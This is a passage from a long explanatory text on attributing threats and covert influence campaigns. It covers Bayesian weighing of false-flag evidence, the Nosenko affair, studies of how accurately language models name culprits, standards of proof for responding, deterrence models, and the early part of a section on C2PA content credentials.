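| The same, after a record shows that G's card paid | 47% | 0.6 | 0.02 | 30 | 96% |

The email is the same in all four rows. In the third, it barely changes the probability that G is responsible. Adding a payment record then restores nearly all the lost certainty, because few impostors could pay with G's card.

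Nobody knows these numbers. Records of past threats could supply rough starting odds, but they would miss every forgery that went undetected, so it is best to try a range. If 30% of impostors can copy the style, G's probability from the style alone is 64%, and if 80% can, it is 40%. An accusation based on style alone would therefore rest on a guess about that share. Adding the payment record raises these probabilities to 98% and 95%, so the guess hardly matters.

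Heuer's sixth step then requires the investigator to question the payment record. The figure of 0.02 is only right if no impostor has inside knowledge of G's finances. Suppose the 60% chance of an impostor includes 10 percentage points for a former member who still has the card details and would use them half the time. After the payment record, the probability is then 84% for G and 13% for the former member. An investigator who never listed the former member would report 96% for G and see no reason to ask who else had the card details.

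From this, the investigator knows what to write down for the eighth step. If the bank reports that somebody stole the card details before the threat, the payment loses most of its value as evidence and the probability that G was responsible falls back towards 47%. If the same email account sent threats in the names of two other groups, an impostor becomes much more likely. Drafts of the threat on a G official's laptop would be strong evidence that G was responsible, provided nobody else had used the laptop.

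The final report should also give the probability as a number or a defined range. Heuer points out that a reader could take "probably" to mean anything from 55% to 85%.

### Ten details from one imitation

Suppose the email has ten features typical of G, such as its logo, its slogan and a habitual misspelling. Someone who treated them as ten separate clues, each with a ratio of 1.33, would multiply the ratios and get about 18, which would raise G's probability from 40% to 92%.

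The true figure is still about 47%. An impostor who gives a chatbot several of G's old emails and asks it to write another gets the logo's wording, the slogan and the misspelling together. Given the first detail, the other nine are nearly certain to appear whether G or the impostor wrote the email, so each has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The weight of a second clue depends on how probable it is under each explanation, given the first.

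Investigators can test whether two clues are separate by asking whether faking one would also have produced the other. All the habits described in a published report about a group count as one clue, since an impostor could have read the report. Three news stories that rely on the same official also count as one. So do an account's name, history and contacts, since a thief who steals the password gets all three. A payment from the group's bank account is separate from its style, because copying the style would not produce the payment. The servers and the target list in the CyberCaliphate case were also separate clues.

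Most clues are partly dependent on one another. For instance, a misspelling that G uses only in private messages is stronger evidence than its slogan, because an impostor would have needed access to those messages. But anyone with that access could have copied other private habits too, so a second private habit would add less evidence than the first.

### Who benefits?

People argue from motive first, but motive is weak evidence whenever several parties stand to gain. The Proud Boys emails of 2020 could have helped Donald Trump by frightening Democrats away from the polls, or helped his opponents by making his supporters look like thugs. Any foreign government that wanted Americans to distrust their election also stood to gain. In the councillor's case, G would gain if the councillor resigned, and its rivals would gain if the police raided G's offices.

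Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, warns that inferring a particular country's guilt from motive produces false accusations, because so many parties have motives. He recommends also considering means and opportunity, and working out before an attack which states would have both the ability and an incentive to use private hackers. Investigators can then check whether the forensic evidence points to a state on that list. This reduces the number of suspects, but a forger could draw up the same list and choose a scapegoat from it.

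An obvious motive is therefore very weak evidence against a suspected group, since hardly any forger would frame a group that had no reason to act. The lack of a motive is more informative, as it was for North Korea in the Olympic Destroyer case. Investigators must also avoid counting motive twice. If G's starting probability is 40% because of its quarrel with the councillor, the quarrel can't be used again as evidence to raise that figure.

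### Suspecting every clue

A false flag is always possible, and investigators can become so worried about one that no evidence satisfies them. This happened at the CIA after Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964. *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (Heuer, 1987) describes how the officers handling his case decided that the KGB had sent him to protect a spy inside the CIA. They confined him for more than three years.

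Every discrepancy in Nosenko's story then counted against him. When he corrected a translator who had translated a repairer of code machines as a mechanic, his questioners accused him of changing his story. They also took the three different dates he gave for joining the KGB as a sign of deception, although a trained impostor would surely have memorised the date. Sources who supported his account became suspects, and the supposed plot grew to include about a dozen of them. One was Yuriy Loginov, a KGB officer who had volunteered to help the CIA. In 1969 he was forced back to the Soviet side in a prisoner exchange that the CIA had encouraged, and he may have been executed.

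The CIA's officers treated Nosenko and the sources who agreed with him as a single forgery, although each deserved some separate weight. This is the opposite mistake to counting one imitation ten times.

Nosenko was eventually cleared because the Soviets would have had to give up so much to stage the alleged deception. His information led the Americans to 52 hidden microphones in their Moscow embassy, 47 of them still working, and to a number of Soviet agents. Believers in the plot replied that its purpose must be even more important than they had thought. Heuer had believed in it too, but began to doubt it when its predictions failed, notably when a long search found no high-level spy. He still thinks the CIA was right to consider the theory but wrong to hold it so firmly that no evidence could count against it. A study released by the CIA (2019) cites a 1968 report in which the agency's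 inspector general blamed preoccupation with Nosenko for the poor performance of the division that ran operations against the Soviet Union.

Some former officers never accepted that Nosenko was genuine. The affair may also have made the CIA too trusting. An introduction to Heuer's article says that Nosenko's exoneration helped make the agency reluctant for years to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was spying for Moscow.

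An investigator who decides that an impostor could have faked anything is giving every clue a probability of 1 under the impostor explanation. If the payment by G's card has a probability of 0.6 under the other explanation, Bayes' rule then lowers G's probability from 47% to 35%, and no clue could ever raise it. This is a mistake because the probabilities of the possible results must add up to 1 under each explanation. An impostor who was certain to pay with G's card could not also have been certain to pay with a stolen card or to use a free account. Investigators can avoid the error by writing down how likely each result is under each explanation before they see the bank's reply.

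If investigators are willing to suspect that any clue was planted, a guilty group can dismiss all the evidence against it. When G says that somebody framed it, investigators can ask who had its card details, when they could have used them and what traces they would have left. A claim of framing without a suspect or a testable prediction should not much lower the probability that G is responsible.

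### How reliably AI systems name a culprit

Security teams now use language models to sort evidence and suggest who was behind an attack, and anyone can ask a chatbot to do the same. Models are good at recognising patterns described in earlier reports. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, and GPT-5 linked attacks to the right group 89% of the time.

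Detecting false flags was much harder. On a scale that combines the share of false flags a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.68. The other general-purpose models scored between 0.44 and 0.67, and models specialised in security scored between 0.29 and 0.58. A common error was to treat a tool that many attackers use as the signature of one group, which is the kind of similarity a forger would create.

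The exact scores may be less reliable than they appear. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight security tests, including one that Meng and colleagues used, and found that a single technical choice could change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. One test stopped recording at the first line break, so a model that reasoned before answering seemed to give no answers.

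WhisperGate, an attack on Ukrainian government systems in January 2022, shows that a model can be confidently wrong about a real case. The attackers posed as Polish hackers. US prosecutors later charged members of the GRU's Unit 29155, which researchers call Ember Bear. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the attack's technical traces and asked it for the five most likely culprits, with a percentage for each.

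| Suspect named by ChatGPT-4o | Stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| Sandworm | 80% |
| APT29 | 70% |
| Gamaredon | 65% |
| Wizard Spider | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 55% |

Ember Bear is missing. The percentages add up to 330, so they can't be the chances that each group was the one responsible. The model also listed Sandworm and APT28 as names for the same group, although they are different GRU units.

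Older statistical methods did little better on the same data. Five of eight classifiers wrongly chose Sandworm, four of them with scores between 69% and 94%. One of the three that correctly chose Ember Bear gave it 92%, so a high score did not distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Human experts had made the same mistake: the security firm ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm, and so did Adamov and Carlsson in earlier work. Adamov and Carlsson report that ChatGPT's answer improved with extra intelligence or further training, and conclude that AI can solve attribution. One attack whose culprit they already knew is weak evidence for that, especially since people had gathered the extra intelligence.

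Models seem to be better at identifying the country behind an attack than the group. In *AURA* (2025), four models from 2024 were significantly more accurate on countries. Knowing the country would help a foreign ministry more than a harassment victim, and a false flag that imitates another country's hackers would mislead the models.

A model's stated confidence is generally a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Attribution in a disputed case is a hard question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test closer to attributing anonymous messages, in which six leading models had to judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was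 either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Confidence depended mostly on which model the researchers asked.

Asking the model for its reasons helps only if somebody checks them. *APTInvestBench* (2026) compared AI-written investigation reports with the records they cited. One report described connections at ten-minute intervals but cited two that were almost 75 minutes apart. Another listed a routine system event as part of a confirmed attack, even though it described the event as normal. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models explained real attacks fairly accurately but flagged a lot of harmless activity, often because a file had an odd name or a program was unusually busy.

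Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't settle the matter either. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three earlier models on 350 real threat reports and found that they were overconfident and gave inconsistent answers to identical questions. Newer models may well do better, but they can still assess only the evidence that people give them.

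A model that attributes a threatening email to suspect G because of its style would also do so if an impostor had copied G's style well. Once the investigator has counted the style as evidence, the model's answer therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a second model that gives the same answer adds no more. Models are more useful for the early steps, such as suggesting suspects nobody has listed or searching thousands of records for a payment that doesn't fit, because a person can check the results.

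## Connecting an operator to a sponsor and deciding whether to accuse

Investigators may be confident who carried out an act and still not know whether anyone ordered it. In the New Hampshire robocall case, Carpenter could name Kramer as his customer because he had kept their messages and the payment records. Sponsors of larger operations are usually more careful, and many put at least one company between themselves and the people who write the posts.

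### Contracts, payments, tasking and shared staff

A contract between a ministry and a marketing firm shows that they did business, but the firm may have run the covert campaign for another client. A payment is better evidence if its date and amount fit the campaign. Instructions to the operator, known as tasking, are better still if they predate the posts and call for something unusual that then appears in them. Shared staff, such as an executive who also holds a government post, make a connection plausible but don't establish it, because officials and media executives in any capital tend to know one another.

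In September 2024 the US Justice Department published an FBI affidavit about Doppelgänger, the campaign that cloned newspaper websites. The affidavit quoted a Russian contractor's notes from meetings with officials in President Putin's administration. Such notes link operator and sponsor far more directly than any pattern in the posts, but a researcher could hardly have obtained them without a leak. The status reports that OpenAI found in a ChatGPT account are similar evidence, but the public has not seen what ties their writer to the police.

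A language model can also write convincing minutes of a meeting that never took place. Investigators should therefore check a leaked document against something a forger could not control, such as a bank's record of a transfer mentioned in the minutes.

AI also makes the size of an operation a weaker clue to state involvement. Smith and colleagues treat signs of funding, such as paid staff, as evidence that a state is involved. A few years ago, thousands of fluent posts a day in five languages implied paid staff, but one person with a chatbot subscription can now produce them.

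### Ten degrees of state involvement

"Russia did it" could mean that Russian officers wrote the posts or that officials applauded them. Smith and colleagues separate such cases with a ten-step scale that the scholar Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks, and ask what evidence each step would need in an influence operation.

| Step | What the state does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
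| State-prohibited | Helps to stop an operation run by others | No clear test, since most influence operations are legal |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Wants to stop it but can't | The same |
| State-ignored | Knows and does nothing | Signs that officials knew |
| State-encouraged | Encourages others to run it, as a matter of policy | Officials repeat its stories, which fit state aims |
| State-shaped | Gives others some support | Informal contacts; stories that change with the official line |
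| State-coordinated | Coordinates others, often covertly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| State-ordered | Directs others to run it | Direct commands, substantial state resources |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials run it without approval | Official involvement, and proof that superiors had not approved |
| State-executed | Runs it with its own staff | Government staff and resources |
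| State-integrated | Runs it with its own staff and outside proxies | Government control of both |

Smith and colleagues doubt that the first two steps suit influence operations, because a democracy can outlaw hacking but can't ban most persuasion without restricting free speech. They also expect much of the evidence for the middle steps to be circumstantial or privately held. A government can still use the scale to choose a response. Smith and colleagues suggest a diplomatic protest for a state-shaped operation and sanctions or legal action for a state-integrated one.

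### What "high confidence" means

Investigators also have to say how sure they are, but they use conflicting terms. Smith and colleagues compare several sets of terms, including those of Microsoft, the research project ADAC.io and STIX, a format that security analysts use to exchange findings.

| Probability | Microsoft and ADAC.io | STIX |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | Very low | Very low |
| 20–39% | Low | Low |
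| 40–59% | Moderate | Medium |
| 60–79% | High | Medium |
| 80–100% | Very high | High |

A finding held with 70% confidence is "high" on Microsoft's scale and "medium" in STIX. Smith and colleagues say the choice of scale matters less than defining each grade, and in their worked example "high" means at least 80%.

That case concerns stories about corruption in Ukraine. Ukrainian analysts collected more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023 and found 86 "incidents", each a cluster of at least six messages on one theme. The sources included 462 directly affiliated with Russia and 223 bots. Linked Telegram channels posted the same material within minutes of each other, which Smith and colleagues rate as moderate-to-high evidence. They rate two other findings as high evidence. A group called the Digital Army of Russia gave out tasks, and the stories followed Russian state messaging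 and surged around events such as President Zelensky's visit to the United States that December. Smith and colleagues had no contracts or payment records, but they conclude with high confidence that the operation was state-shaped to state-coordinated by Russia.

The verdict's claim of state coordination is less well supported than its weaker claim. By their own test, evidence of state coordination would include contracts, shared information or technical help, and they had little of this. Instructions from the Digital Army of Russia show that the group coordinated the posts, but not that it was connected to the government. The confidence figure also covers both claims together, so the probability that the operation was specifically state-coordinated must be lower.

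The evidence from the stories is partly circular. The analysts classed incidents as pro-Kremlin because of their stories and the channels that carried them, so the resemblance to Kremlin stories isn't fresh evidence that the Kremlin was involved.

### Three possible sponsors for PRISONBREAK

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had to choose between possible sponsors for a network it calls PRISONBREAK. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts were created in 2023 but made 99.5% of their posts from January 2025 on, and about half seem to have registered with the same uncommon email domain. This is good evidence that one team ran them.

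The best clue to the sponsor came on 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Tehran's Evin Prison. According to Human Rights Watch, the strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05, while the strikes were still under way, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. From 12:36 the network told people that the area was safe and that they should go free the prisoners.

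Fittarelli and colleagues compared three explanations, using Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. They rated the likelihood that an Israeli agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, was responsible as high, that the US government was responsible as medium-high, and that any other government was responsible as low. They inferred from the video's timing that the operators knew about the strikes in advance. As evidence against US responsibility, they noted that the network's hours matched a Middle Eastern working day, that it promoted a pro-Israeli account, and that Israel's foreign minister reposted the video. They considered the attribution inconclusive because outsiders can't see X's internal data on the accounts.

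Israel seems the most likely sponsor, but some of the clues are weak. A network posing as Iranians would keep Iranian hours wherever its staff were. The video could have fooled the minister, as it fooled news editors. The operators had 48 minutes between the first strike and the post. Fittarelli and colleagues concede that a professional team could have produced the content quickly without advance notice, though they think it less likely. Faster video generators will make this more plausible, so such timing will be weaker evidence in future cases.

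The ratings probably describe how well each explanation fits the evidence, not how likely it is. If "high" meant a probability of at least 60%, as on Microsoft's scale, the other two explanations would share at most 40%, and "medium-high" would be an odd rating for the American one. All three suspects are governments, so a reader can't tell how an exile group acting without a state would have scored.

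### How much proof each response needs

The proof required depends on the response. The evidence against PRISONBREAK is strong enough for X to remove the accounts, but not strong enough to convict anyone.

| Response | Who decides | What they must show | Is the sponsor needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform ban | The company | That the accounts broke its rules, for example by hiding their coordination | No |
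| Sanctions | Ministers or officials, with limited review by courts | In the UK, reasonable grounds to suspect involvement; in the EU, a sufficiently solid factual basis | Often, because many sanctions target people who act for a state |
| Criminal conviction | A jury or judge | Every element of the offence, beyond reasonable doubt | Only if the sponsor is on trial or the offence requires one |
| State responsibility in international law | Other states, or an international court that has jurisdiction | That the conduct was legally the state's own and broke an international obligation | Yes |

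If investigators think it 85% likely that someone ran a covert campaign, that is more than enough for a platform to ban him and probably enough for British sanctions. It would not be enough for a conviction, although courts avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt. A defendant can also challenge the evidence in open court, while someone on a sanctions list may be unable to if the government relies on secret intelligence. A harassment victim seeking a protective order in the United States usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

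Platforms have the lowest threshold for acting, but their decisions can be contested. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give users reasons for a removal and a way to appeal. Smith and colleagues expect organisations linked to Russia to challenge such decisions in court.

State responsibility is the hardest to prove. A state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private operators who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and helped plan their operations. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses unless it had effective control of the operations in which those abuses occurred. By that test, the state-shaped to state-coordinated campaign about Ukrainian corruption would probably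 not count as Russia's own act. A state-ordered campaign would count, and one run by rogue officials usually would too, because a state is responsible for officials who exceed their authority while acting in their official capacity.

Even perfect attribution might not show that a state broke international law. The law forbids states to coerce one another in their internal affairs, but spreading lies to change opinions is usually not coercion. Governments therefore tend to accuse sponsors in public without bringing a legal claim.

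### When governments should go public

In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) advise governments to decide before an attack happens what they want an accusation to achieve. The goal might be to establish that certain conduct is unacceptable, deter the attacker, disrupt its work, warn potential victims or unite allies. An agency may also want to publicize its skills when it asks for a budget.

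Some of these aims are more realistic than others. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine state-linked hacking groups, which found that public exposure did not deter them but that they went quiet for a time afterwards. Warnings can also help defenders. Anne Neuberger, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that administrators fixed a software flaw faster when they learned that a foreign intelligence service was exploiting it.

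With its aim settled, a government should weigh four matters:

- **Intelligence.** How certain is it, and would an accusation reveal its sources? A hacking group that learns it is being watched may change its methods or stop, and its watchers then lose sight of it. A security company or newspaper may also publish first.
- **Severity.** How much harm did the attack do, and is it the kind of thing the accuser does too? Almost every state spies, so an accusation of spying is a poor way to set a rule.
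- **Geopolitics.** How would the accused state and the accuser's allies respond?
- **What happens next.** Does the government have a response ready if the attacker ignores the accusation?

Some attackers want the credit. Egloff and Smeets give the hypothetical example of Islamic State briefly knocking a British government website offline. A public accusation would not shame the group and might make it look more dangerous than it is. Egloff and Smeets recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", which means keeping a consistent goal while judging the risks case by case.

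Their advice was written for hacking, and exposure may achieve less against influence operations. Exposure disrupts a hacking group most when it reveals expensive tools that nobody else knew about. An operator who uses a commercial chatbot and disposable accounts has little to rebuild. Warning the audience is probably the better reason to expose such a campaign.

### The political risk at home

A government that accuses a foreign state of manipulating voters also implies that those voters can be manipulated. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution*, call the resulting problem an "uncertainty loop". The government weighs the risks of speaking at a particular moment without knowing how much harm the campaign has done or how the public and foreign states would react. Its decision then changes the political situation and creates new uncertainties,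 so it has to weigh the risks again.

In 2016, the Obama administration risked political criticism whether it responded forcefully to Russian interference or held back. A month before the presidential election, the government accused Russia of directing the theft of Democratic Party emails. Obama waited until late December to announce sanctions, and in January 2017 the intelligence agencies published their finding that Putin had ordered a wider influence campaign. A Senate committee later found that officials had tempered their response partly because they feared seeming to help Hillary Clinton. Donald Trump blamed Obama for failing to act.

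Hedling and Ördén compare this with two other strategies. Before Germany's 2021 election, false stories and doctored nude pictures targeted Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate for chancellor. The government did not publicly blame a foreign state for them, although that September it blamed Russia's GRU for phishing attacks on members of parliament. German media had also questioned whether a mother could lead the country, so Russian sexism would have been hard to separate from domestic sexism. During the Covid-19 pandemic, EU governments let the EU's diplomatic service accuse Russia and China. This spared each government a quarrel with its own lockdown protesters. But EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit research group, objected that most of the false claims came from inside the EU.

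The loop is a good account of why governments with similar evidence act differently, but Hedling and Ördén infer motives largely from timing and published reports and do not claim to have shown what caused each decision. A government that stays silent for lack of evidence may look much the same as one that stays silent out of caution.

### Accusing on a guess

Journalists and the public can name a culprit without any of this deliberation. Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, describes the case of Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was suing a former staff member for defamation. On 19 August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted oddly similar messages in her support. Hardly anyone saw the originals, but real users shared screenshots with hundreds of thousands of people and speculated that Reynolds had paid for bots. A small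 news outlet offered $5,000 for proof of who was behind them.

Within two days the story was national news. Some reports said a foreign state was the likely culprit, and Reynolds's lawyer told the court that foreign states might be targeting her. Thomas examined the accounts and found no evidence for either theory. The same accounts posed as people from different countries, commented on whatever was in the news and took both sides. They also followed many cryptocurrency and marketing accounts. Thomas thinks somebody probably built them to sell as fake followers and used AI-written posts to make them look human.

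The messages did harm even though they fooled almost nobody. People who disliked Reynolds saw a dishonest politician, while others saw a foreign attack. Thomas advises journalists to take time to check and to tell readers when proof is lacking, and argues that a claim of covert state activity needs a high standard of proof because such operations are a tiny share of what happens on any platform. The prior odds of state involvement are therefore low, and cheap text generators lower them further by adding commercial spam that looks political.

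Governments also misidentify attackers. In 1998, US officials initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into Defense Department networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case to introduce a mathematical model of how uncertainty about the culprit affects deterrence.

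### A model with many suspects

The model has one defender and *n* possible attackers, and works as follows:

1. Chance may give one attacker an opportunity. That attacker knows what it would gain from attacking, *x*, measured against the cost of being punished, which is set at 1.
2. The defender sees a signal, which may be nothing unusual, a vague sign of trouble or a clue that points to somebody. The signal is noisy. It can be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker.
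3. The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each suspect is to be guilty, given the signal and how often each is expected to attack.
4. Punishing a guilty attacker brings the defender a benefit *y*, between 0 and 1. Punishing an innocent one brings *y* − 1, which is a loss. The defender therefore punishes a suspect whose probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.4, that means above 60%.
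5. An attacker strikes only if its gain is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its chance of being punished.

Attacker *i* attacks if *x* is greater than the sum, over all signals, of (*a* − *b*) × *r*. Here *a* is the probability of the signal if *i* attacks, *b* is its probability if nobody does, and *r* is the probability that the defender punishes *i* after seeing it. If the defender would punish *i* just as often without an attack, the threat of punishment does not deter *i*.

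Now suppose there are two attackers, A and B, and a certain clue appears after 70% of B's attacks and 30% of A's. If both attack equally often, the clue makes B 70% likely to be guilty, and a defender with a 60% threshold punishes B. Then A starts to attack three times as often. The same clue now makes B only 44% likely to be guilty, since 0.7 is 44% of 0.7 plus 0.9. B goes unpunished and has more reason to attack. (The example ignores false alarms.)

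This is why one attacker's aggression emboldens the rest. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government can't safely concentrate on its worst enemies, because others can attack and expect those enemies to be blamed. The escalation has a limit, and the model has only one stable outcome, because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes compared with the others. If all of them double their attacks, none becomes less suspect.

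In an extension of the model, an attacker that can stage false flags tends to imitate rivals that are aggressive and easy to identify. Russia's imitation of North Korea at the 2018 Olympics is consistent with this, since North Korea already had a reputation for hacking. But a few selected examples can't test the model, and we can only select from false flags that were exposed.

### How better attribution can backfire

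Some improvements in attribution, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose culprits can be identified correctly, always strengthen deterrence in the model. Others can weaken it. In an example with a single attacker, the attacker's gain is 1/3, and the defender punishes only if guilt is at least 50% likely. At first the defender can see only a vague sign, such as traffic from the attacker's servers. Then the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses.

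| What the defender sees | If there was no attack | After an attack, old method | After an attack, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A vague sign | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| The unique code | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

With the old method, the attacker strikes at a quarter of its opportunities. A vague sign is then 50% likely to mean an attack, because vague signs come from attacks (1/4 × 3/4) as often as from non-attacks (3/4 × 1/4). If the attacker struck less often, the defender would ignore vague signs, and attacking would be safe. If it struck more often, the defender would always punish them, and attacking would not be worthwhile. The defender punishes two thirds of vague signs, which is just enough to cancel the attacker's gain.

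With the new method, the defender always punishes when it finds the code. But a vague sign without the code is now more likely to be a false alarm, since a real attack might have left the code behind. The attacker therefore has to strike in a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter, before a vague sign is 50% likely to mean an attack. The defender punishes only a third of the vague signs. The code alone can't deter the attacker, because it turns up after only a quarter of attacks and the gain from attacking is 1/3. Attacks therefore become more frequent even though the defender has more information, and if they do enough harm, the defender would be better off without the new method.

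Baliga and colleagues suggest that a defender should commit in advance to punish more readily after some signals, though not all, than it would want to at the time. Committing to act on weaker evidence also raises the risk of punishing an innocent party. The defender's best policy in their model takes into account the harm this mistake does to the defender, but not the harm to the innocent party.

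The result also requires attackers to know how good the defender's methods are. A government that improves its methods secretly can only gain. This is a reason to keep new methods secret, but doing so conflicts with publishing the evidence so that outsiders can check an accusation.

### When to tolerate an attack

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) begins with victims who often know the culprit but may be unable to do anything about it. In 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Syria did not immediately accuse Israel. When China cut off exports of rare earths to press Japan to release a fishing captain, Japan did not accuse China directly either.

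The "blame game" model has one attacker and one victim. The attacker may be vulnerable to blame or not, and the victim may not know whether it is. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain, *g*. Blaming an invulnerable one makes the victim look weak, a loss of *C*. Staying silent also brings a loss, *n*, such as from public anger. A victim who is unsure should accuse only if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

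If *C* is 10, *g* is 6 and *n* is 2, that threshold is 50%. If public anger raises *n* to 6, the threshold falls to 25%. Public pressure can therefore push a government into an accusation that achieves nothing. Edwards and colleagues see an example in 2016, when Obama accused Russia despite doubting that shaming Putin would work.

Better attribution rarely helps the victim in this model, but for a simpler reason than in Baliga and colleagues' example. An invulnerable attacker strikes whether or not the victim can identify it, so tolerating a mild attack may be rational. The victim can only reduce the attacker's gain or find a way to make blame damaging. The game has only two players, so it leaves out third parties who might take silence as permission. The model with many suspects is stronger on this point. The game does allow for mistaken accusations, since a victim who wrongly believes that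 the other side attacked will blame it under the same conditions. If the accused strikes back, an outsider or an accident can start a conflict between two sides that were at peace.

### Where the models fail for private harassers

Both models assume that attackers weigh gains against punishment. Some harassers do, such as a colleague seeking a promotion, but an obsessed former partner may want the attention that an accusation brings. Baliga and colleagues also assume that the defender can list the possible attackers and knows roughly how often each strikes. A person with a large online following may have thousands of potential harassers and know nothing about most of them.

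The model's least realistic assumption for harassment is that the victim can punish the attacker. A state can impose sanctions, but a private person has to persuade the police, an employer or a court to act. Accusing a violent man may also put the accuser in danger, which is much worse than looking weak. Most harassers don't know what the police can trace, so better tracing is less likely to backfire in the way the model describes.

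Some of this reasoning also applies to personal harassment. Edwards and colleagues suggest that their game could describe a bullied child deciding whether to accuse someone in a position of power. A harasser with a job and a reputation has something to lose from being blamed, while an anonymous stranger abroad usually doesn't. Harassers can also hide behind a more obvious suspect, such as someone in a public feud with the victim. If a former partner has already sent threats, a neighbour can send one with less risk of being blamed. The police should remember this when the obvious suspect denies sending a message.

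### An independent body to name culprits

Governments often accuse rivals while keeping their evidence secret, which has led to proposals for a neutral investigator. In 2017 Microsoft called for an international organisation to investigate attacks by states and publish its evidence. The same year, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a consortium of outside experts that would exclude governments. Neither plan has produced a working body.

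The investigation of chemical weapons attacks in Syria is a precedent for letting an international body assign blame. In 2018 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave it the power to name those responsible for the attacks, and in 2020 it blamed the Syrian air force for three of them. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, but other governments could rely on it without having to trust American or British intelligence.

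An equivalent for influence operations would be harder to build. No treaty bans them, so states have not agreed on what the body would be looking for. Chemical inspectors can test samples in several laboratories, but platforms, AI providers and intelligence agencies hold the best evidence about a covert campaign. Without the power to demand that evidence, the body would have little more to work with than Citizen Lab had. Smith and colleagues recommend better mechanisms for secure access to company and classified data, which would help existing investigators with or without a new body.

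Both models suggest limits to what such a body could achieve. Its verdict would not make an invulnerable sponsor vulnerable. If governments promised to act only on its verdicts, its silence might be taken as a sign of innocence, as the missing code was in Baliga and colleagues' example. Sponsors could then exploit cases where the evidence was strong but not conclusive. The body would do more good by reducing false alarms and confidentially checking whether a platform's data supported its accusation.

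A more modest version existed in 2020, when the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab ran a tracker that rated claims of foreign interference in the US election for credibility, bias, evidence and transparency. It did not need secret data. A similar service could have warned Australian editors within hours that nobody had offered any evidence of a foreign state behind the Reynolds posts.

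## Marking content and verifying senders at the source

Investigators usually start work after a fake has spread, but companies and governments are also trying to make fakes easier to recognise from the start. One way is to mark what AI makes, so that anyone can check whether a picture, recording or text came from an AI tool. The other is to let genuine people and institutions prove that a message is theirs, so that an impostor's message stands out because it lacks the proof. Marking works only if the impostor uses a tool that marks its output, while sender verification doesn't depend on the impostor's tool but does require the real sender to take part and the recipient to check.

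### Content credentials, from camera to viewer

A content credential is a signed record, attached to a file, of how somebody made the file and changed it. Most companies that use them follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. For a news photograph, the standard works roughly like this:

1. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a record of the time, the device and how it made the picture.
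2. The camera adds a hash of the picture to the record, so that any later change to the file will show.
3. The camera signs the record with a secret key stored inside it. A certificate shows who is responsible for the key, much as an identity card does for a person. C2PA (2025) chose the kind of certificate that secure websites already use.
4. If an editor crops the picture, the editing program adds a second signed record that describes the change and refers to the first.
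5. The reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures, and looks up whether each certificate came from a trusted issuer and is still valid.

An AI image generator can follow the same steps, except that its record states that AI made the file. The standard therefore works for both strategies.

A valid credential shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of an image on a monitor. The name on the certificate is reliable only if the certificate was issued by a trusted party, since anyone can create their own and sign a file with it.

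In May 2026, Canon introduced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history (Canon, 2026). It works with two of the company's professional cameras. A harassment victim is unlikely to own one, so for now credentials protect newsrooms much better than they protect private people.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

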